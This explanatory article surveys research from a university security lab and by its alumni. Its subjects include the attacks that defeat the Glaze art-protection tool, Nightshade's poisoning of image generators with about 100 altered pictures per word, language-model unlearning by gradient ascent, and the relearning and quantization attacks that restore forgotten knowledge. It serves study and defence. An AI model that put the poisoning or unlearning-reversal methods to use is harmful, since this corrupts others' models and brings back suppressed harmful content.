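Against Glaze 1.1.1, workers preferred that imitation about 30% of the time even when the researchers did not try to get around the tool. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original study implied at most 10%. They attribute the gap mainly to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist cannot control. Cleaning the pictures first with readily available tools raised the median to 40%. When the researchers tried four methods and kept the best result for each picture, the imitations were indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected pictures for most of the artists.

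A figure of 40% means that Glaze still had some effect, but it protected some artists much better than others, and artists have no way to check how well it works for them. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study critical of the tools. They argue that ordinary viewers matter too, as potential customers.

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about their attacks before publishing. Version 2.0, which had come out after their user study, did not stop the attacks. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues say protects against the specific methods they described but does nothing for pictures artists had already posted. The project's home page, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, lists 2.2 as the current version, with support for newer graphics cards but no further change to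 the protection.

### Nightshade: poisoning a word

Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating a particular artist, while Nightshade is meant to damage the general-purpose generator itself, to give its maker a reason not to take pictures without permission. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe how a person can corrupt a generator's response to a single word, such as "dog", by posting altered pictures that the maker later collects. The attack works without a trigger in the user's prompt.

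Image generators learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but each word appears in only a tiny fraction of the captions. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million pictures, "dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions, and more than 92% of the nouns appear in under 0.04%. To poison what a generator learns about "dragon", an attacker therefore has to outweigh only the pictures connected with dragons.

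The team began by giving cat pictures captions about dogs. Between 500 and 1,000 of these were enough to poison an image generator, but a program that checks captions against pictures caught 89% of them. Nightshade instead starts with real dog pictures and true captions, then gives each picture the features of a cat, using much the same search as Fawkes and Glaze. The generator produces the cat pictures used as targets from the prompt "a photo of cat", so they show typical cats, and the poisoned pictures all push the generator in the same direction. Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

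With about 100 poisoned pictures, the generator produced the wrong object or style around 85% of the time. With 50, it did so 70–80% of the time. Poisoning it with Glaze's method took about 800 pictures.

These small numbers apply to existing generators that the team updated with 100,000 new pictures. When the team trained a generator from scratch, the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the word, and averaged 2% of that number. At that rate, corrupting "dragon" in a generator trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take roughly 12,000 poisoned pictures, which many artists working together could produce but one artist probably could not. In the 2025 study of language models, by contrast, larger training sets did not require more poison.

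The damage also spreads to related words, so a company cannot avoid it by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' requests. The team measured the distances between words in the generator's text features and how often each word produced the wrong picture.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Words in this range | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
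| Under 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows essentially no effect, since clean generators also fail up to 8% of the time. The poison also spread between more loosely associated prompts. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, but did not affect those in Van Gogh's style. When the team poisoned 250 different words with 100 pictures each, the generator became worse at everything, including requests for "a person" or "a painting".

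Shan and colleagues tested several defences that a company might use against Nightshade. Removing suspicious pictures or recaptioning every picture lowered its success rate by less than six percentage points. They acknowledged that a company could build a better filter for this particular poison, but argued that the artist would still benefit, because the company would discard the poisoned pictures instead of training on them.

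LightShed, a program that Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented at USENIX Security, weakens that argument because it both detects and removes the alterations. It recognised Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student. A company could therefore clean the pictures and train on them. In their summary in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), the researchers write that both Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection".

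### How much the order of moves matters

A patient attacker is most dangerous to people protecting their faces, and somewhat less so to artists, who can change their style. More than 81% of artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less worried about someone copying their old work. Over 40% of the artists with work online also expected to add more than 25% to it each year, which would increase the protected share. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that this helps young artists more than established ones with a settled style and hundreds of unprotected pictures in circulation.

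But people who want to copy art may not have to wait, because Hönig and colleagues' most successful methods used techniques that already existed when the protective tools came out. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can now overcome protective alterations, and warns that future models may do so more effectively.

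The objection is weakest against Nightshade, because it does not need to work forever. It only has to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use than licensed ones. LightShed lowers that expense, but a company would still have to run it or a similar tool over an enormous collection, and keep it up to date as the poison changes. None of these experiments shows whether this would cost enough to change a company's behaviour. Shan and colleagues tested generators that they had trained or updated themselves, so their results are not evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial one.

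The best defence of Glaze is the more modest one that it is a temporary measure. Its makers told users this from the start, and hoped it would give artists some protection until courts and legislators acted. It probably does stop some casual imitators. Hönig and colleagues stress the danger that artists who trust it may post work they would otherwise have kept private.

### Who uses the tools

Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, a few months after its release, and they downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days. The best recent figure is the 13 million for both tools in Zhao's speaker biography, as Glaze's home page gives no current total. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download several versions and never protect a picture.

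For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. About 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work, although the survey may have attracted people with strong opinions. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many used Glaze or Nightshade, and say that researchers still know little about how artists use such tools.

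Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in spring 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. One had stopped putting art online and shared it only in person. Another had seen fan fiction writers put notes above their stories asking AI companies not to use them. Companies can easily ignore such notes. Keeping art offline means losing the audience that Glaze was supposed to preserve, but it is the only one of these precautions that better software cannot later undo.

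## Later careers and how the lab's approach spread

Bolun Wang was the first of the four to leave. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Wang's thesis, *Improving and Securing Machine Learning Systems*, under Santa Barbara in 2018. On an undated personal page, *Bolun Wang*, Wang describes being an engineer at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and leading the team that protects TikTok's "Community Health". Wang gives no details of that work. The most recent paper Wang lists is a 2020 paper on detecting deepfake images, co-written with Bimal Viswanath. The TikTok job seems at least as close to the lab's older research as to backdoors, since Wang also studied an anonymous social network, a livestreaming service and fake drivers on Waze as a student.

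### Yao: making a language model forget

Yuanshun Yao also went to ByteDance, and by 2023 was working in its research group in San Jose. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) looked for a cheap way to stop a language model from producing harmful advice, passages from a copyrighted book or false answers. Unlike Neural Cleanse, which had used unlearning to repair image classifiers, their method starts with examples of prompts and the bad answers they produce. Collecting these examples from users and testers costs much less than paying people to write good answers.

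Each training step then combines three adjustments to the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{nor}}.$$

$L_{\text{fgt}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the bad answers with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes those answers less likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent. $L_{\text{rdn}}$ trains the model to give unrelated but grammatical answers to the same prompts, which helps preserve its ability to write sentences. $L_{\text{nor}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have drifted from the original model's. The numbers $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ set the weight of each adjustment.

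The loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. After about 200 batches of examples, it had risen so far that the model seemed to have forgotten the bad answers, but the model kept producing harmful ones until about 1,000 batches. By then, a model trained with gradient ascent alone also gave nonsense answers to ordinary questions. If the bad examples were questions and answers and the ordinary ones were passages from books, the model could also learn to react to the format and forget nothing.

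Yao and colleagues used a small model with 1.3 billion parameters to compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to make a model's answers acceptable. "Variety" is the share of distinct tokens in the answers.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers to prompts used in unlearning | Harmful answers to new prompts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.79 |
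| After full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.87 |
| Unlearning without random answers | 1% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Unlearning with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Unlearning with a stock refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.86 |

Unlearning took about 2% as much computing time as RLHF. The version without random answers produced fewer harmful answers than RLHF, but mostly because it returned blank space or gibberish. Yao and colleagues say this is the best one can expect without examples of good answers. The stock refusal, "I can't assist it", is a more useful result, but its high variety score means little because such a short sentence repeats no words.

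For the copyright test, the team first trained its models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to ensure the models had seen it. Given 200 characters of the book, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model continued with text close enough to the original to count as a leak 81% of the time. After unlearning, it did so 1% of the time, even for passages left out of the unlearning set, and mostly repeated a single character instead. False answers to misleading questions fell from 49.5% to 11.5%. As Yao and colleagues explain, the model only had to learn to recognise such questions and stop answering them, so the drop does not mean it became more truthful.

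This work keeps the lab's interest in repairing a model after training, but relies on the company to make the repair. An author can ask for a book's removal but has to trust the company to do it, whereas people can use Fawkes and Glaze themselves. There is little sign that Yao was building directly on the lab's papers. *Large Language Model Unlearning* cites another group's work on removing backdoors by unlearning, but not Neural Cleanse.

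The 2023 experiments did not include an attacker who tries to recover the forgotten text. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made such an attacker central and recommended training against one, as in a two-player game where one side removes information and the other tries to extract it. They also distinguished two aims that researchers often conflate: removing the influence of particular data, which matters most for intellectual property, and removing a capability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, which matters more for safety. They doubted that instructions or filters placed around an unchanged model could achieve either aim well, because attackers can often get past them.

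### Whether forgotten material stays forgotten

Researchers have since found several ways to recover unlearned knowledge. In one test, they divide a set of unlearned facts in two, retrain the model on the first half and ask it about the second. A model that had lost the second half should not recover it, because the retraining data contains none of those facts. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), a 2024 study of this kind by Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88% of the supposedly lost knowledge from models treated with leading unlearning methods. Retraining on unrelated, harmless tasks can also undo unlearning, so anyone who retrains a downloaded open model could reverse it by accident.

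Compressing a model can also undo forgetting. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it costs less to run. Jialu Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, note that this weakens forgetting more than it harms the model's general usefulness. They made forgetting more durable by changing only the layers that matter most for it. In the tests reported in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), removed content came back after quantization much more readily than removed hazardous knowledge did, which is a particular problem for authors. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, also ranged from almost none to nearly complete, depending on the method.

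These results suggest that many methods suppress a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) test for this by comparing the unlearned model with a "full" model trained on the facts and a "clean" model trained without them. They copy the clean model's internal values into one layer of the full model and measure how far the correct answer's log-probability falls, then repeat this with the unlearned model's values. If the clean values lower the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned values lower it by 0.5, that layer has lost only a quarter of the knowledge. A weighted average over the layers gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased).

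Lee and colleagues tested how well 20 such measures could distinguish 30 models that had learned a set of facts from 30 that had not. A perfect measure would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Their own measure scored 0.971, while ROUGE, a common measure that compares the wording of a model's answers with the correct ones, scored 0.722. However, their method needs a clean model, and people use unlearning because training one is too expensive. The method can therefore show which techniques work on small test models, but not certify that a large commercial model has forgotten a particular book.

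*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) criticizes how widely the term is applied to language models. In earlier research on classifiers, unlearning meant producing a model equivalent to one that had never seen the data. Yao and colleagues said in 2023 that their goal was instead to change the model's answers. Changing the answers may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and wants to stop its model from reciting a novel, but it is not enough for a company that publishes its weights or for people who want their data out of the model.

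### Wenger: who takes data, and what models do with it

Emily Wenger finished her doctorate in 2023 and joined Duke on 1 July 2024, according to Duke's engineering school. She is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering and of computer science, and runs the Argus Lab, which says it studies problems "at the intersection of AI, computer security, and society".

Wenger's biggest departure from the Chicago work is in cryptography. Since 2022, she and researchers at Meta AI have used machine learning to attack learning with errors, the mathematical problem behind recent encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker sees many pairs $(a,b)$, where $b = a\cdot s + e \pmod q$, and has to find the secret list of numbers $s$. Without the small random errors $e$, ordinary algebra would recover $s$. The team trains a neural network on such pairs and uses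 the trained network to find the secret. Its papers deal with simplified secrets, such as those containing only zeros and ones, or mostly zeros. According to one abstract on Duke University's list of Wenger's publications, these attacks outperform classical algebraic ones in certain settings but struggle with more complex versions of the problem. In 2023 Wenger said the attacks had not broken any standardised encryption. Neither Zhao nor Zheng is an author of this work, and it has little to do with people's control over their data.

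"Data isotopes" are much more closely connected with Chicago, as Wenger developed them with Zhao, Xiuyu Li and Vitaly Shmatikov. Their paper appeared in 2024, according to the Argus Lab. Someone adds a faint mark to some of their pictures before posting them. If a company trains a classifier on those pictures, the classifier learns to associate the mark with their label. The mark then works as a backdoor that the owner can use to detect the training. The owner sends the classifier other pictures, with and without the mark, and tests whether the mark raises the score for that label by more than chance would explain. The mark does not stop anyone from using the pictures, so it cannot replace Fawkes, but it could give their owner evidence for a complaint.

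At Duke, Wenger has turned more to measuring how AI companies and their models behave. Many websites carry a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages automated scrapers may collect. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), including Wenger, used their university's web logs to see how scrapers responded when the researchers changed the instructions. Scrapers were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. One university's sites may not attract the same scrapers as an artist's portfolio, but the study gives artists good reason to doubt that robots.txt will protect their work.

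Two other studies are about whether AI is making creative work more alike. Earlier research had found that people who write with a language model produce a narrower range of ideas, but it had looked at one model at a time, which left open whether switching models would help. Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models. In *Large Language Models Are Homogeneously Creative*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, they report that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did, so changing models would not help much. However, answers to short tests are very different from a finished story, and a writer can reject a model's first suggestion.

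Models may also become more alike by learning from one another. In 2024, Wenger wrote a commentary for *Nature* on models that degenerate into gibberish when they train on too much AI-generated text, according to her Duke faculty page. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) then used a mathematical model and experiments to study what happens when models train on other models' output. They found that a model can learn ideas missing from its own training data, but that the models may also converge in how they perform on shared tasks.

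Wenger has brought the subject into her teaching. She and Richard So, a professor of digital humanities, lead a team of Duke students studying how AI affects creative culture, according to Duke Today's *What Happens to Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026). The students are collecting data on whether musicians lose listeners after Spotify labels their music as AI-generated. They are also asking whether musicians change their work to avoid the label, and what happens to those who receive it by mistake. These mistaken labels are much like the false alarms in Neural Cleanse, except that they could cost musicians their income.

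Her public remarks about AI companies are milder than Zhao's or Shan's. In 2023 she compared Fawkes and Glaze to a stronger form of watermark, and said it was hard to keep up because "every day there's a new funky generative AI system". While still a student, she told AI and Faith's *Featured Interview* that people had asked her many questions about AI ethics after some of her research drew public attention. She had known little about the subject and began to study it.

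### Shan: from protective tools to licences and audits

Shawn Shan stayed in Chicago longest. He had been in the lab since his undergraduate years and built Fawkes as a senior, according to Claire Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department. In 2024 MIT Technology Review named him Innovator of the Year and put him on its list of 35 innovators under 35, which had included Zheng in 2005 and Zhao in 2006. Forbes had already put Shan, Wenger and Jenna Cryan on its list of young achievers for Glaze, according to the university's *Three UChicago PhD Students from the Department of Computer Science*. Shan is now an assistant professor of computer science at Dartmouth.

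He has kept to the lab's approach more openly than the other three. He told MIT Technology Review that he would be in the Glaze and Nightshade project "for life" and hoped to adapt the tools for games, music and journalism. He also credits Zhao and Zheng with guiding him "in identifying meaningful problems", the clearest statement by any of the four of what they took from their advisers.

His plans go beyond protective software. According to Fu, he wants to develop fair and secure ways for data owners to license their work to the makers of AI models, and to discuss the necessary regulation with agencies in the United States and Europe. He also wants to help regulators audit models and enforce the law. Licensing fits with Nightshade, which he hopes will push companies to ask for consent. Auditing would be a bigger change, because the protective tools work without a company's consent or legal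 power, while an auditor usually needs one or the other to get some access to the company's models or training data.

Shan does not expect the law to replace the tools. He told the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, that even a perfect law would leave out people in other jurisdictions, and "they are the ones who really need some tools to protect them". This partly answers Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' call for legislation. He argues that people need protection, but this does not show that any particular tool provides it.

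Shan has also complained that most of the people and money in technology go into developing AI, and that this makes it hard to take a critical view. When Chicago magazine raised the possibility of a backlash from large companies, he replied that with so much at stake, "my personal risk is less important". He had worked at one such company, Meta, as a software engineer for two summers, according to *Sixiong Shan*, a University of Chicago profile from his student days.

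### Collaborators and current students

The lab's influence on its collaborators is harder to trace. Viswanath was already at Virginia Tech when *Neural Cleanse* appeared, and the deepfake paper with Wang shows that the two kept working together, but not that Viswanath learned this way of working from the Chicago lab.

The current students are better evidence of how the lab's approach spread, because Zhao and Zheng advise them. Stanley Wu, a former data scientist at the marketing company Klaviyo, is looking for "solutions for people affected by generative AI systems", according to Wu's University of Chicago profile. That is close to Zhao's own description of the lab's purpose. Anna Ha's undated University of Chicago profile describes a more traditional security goal of protecting users against malicious attacks.

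Cathy Li worked on cryptanalysis, Wenger's other field, at Meta AI before starting a doctorate in the lab, according to Li's University of Chicago profile. Li wrote four of the papers on learning with errors with Wenger, two of them as first author. Li now studies attacks and defences that could make models safer to use, and what those attacks reveal about how machine learning works. The joint papers connect Li to a former student of the lab, but they cannot show whether Wenger suggested the move to Chicago.
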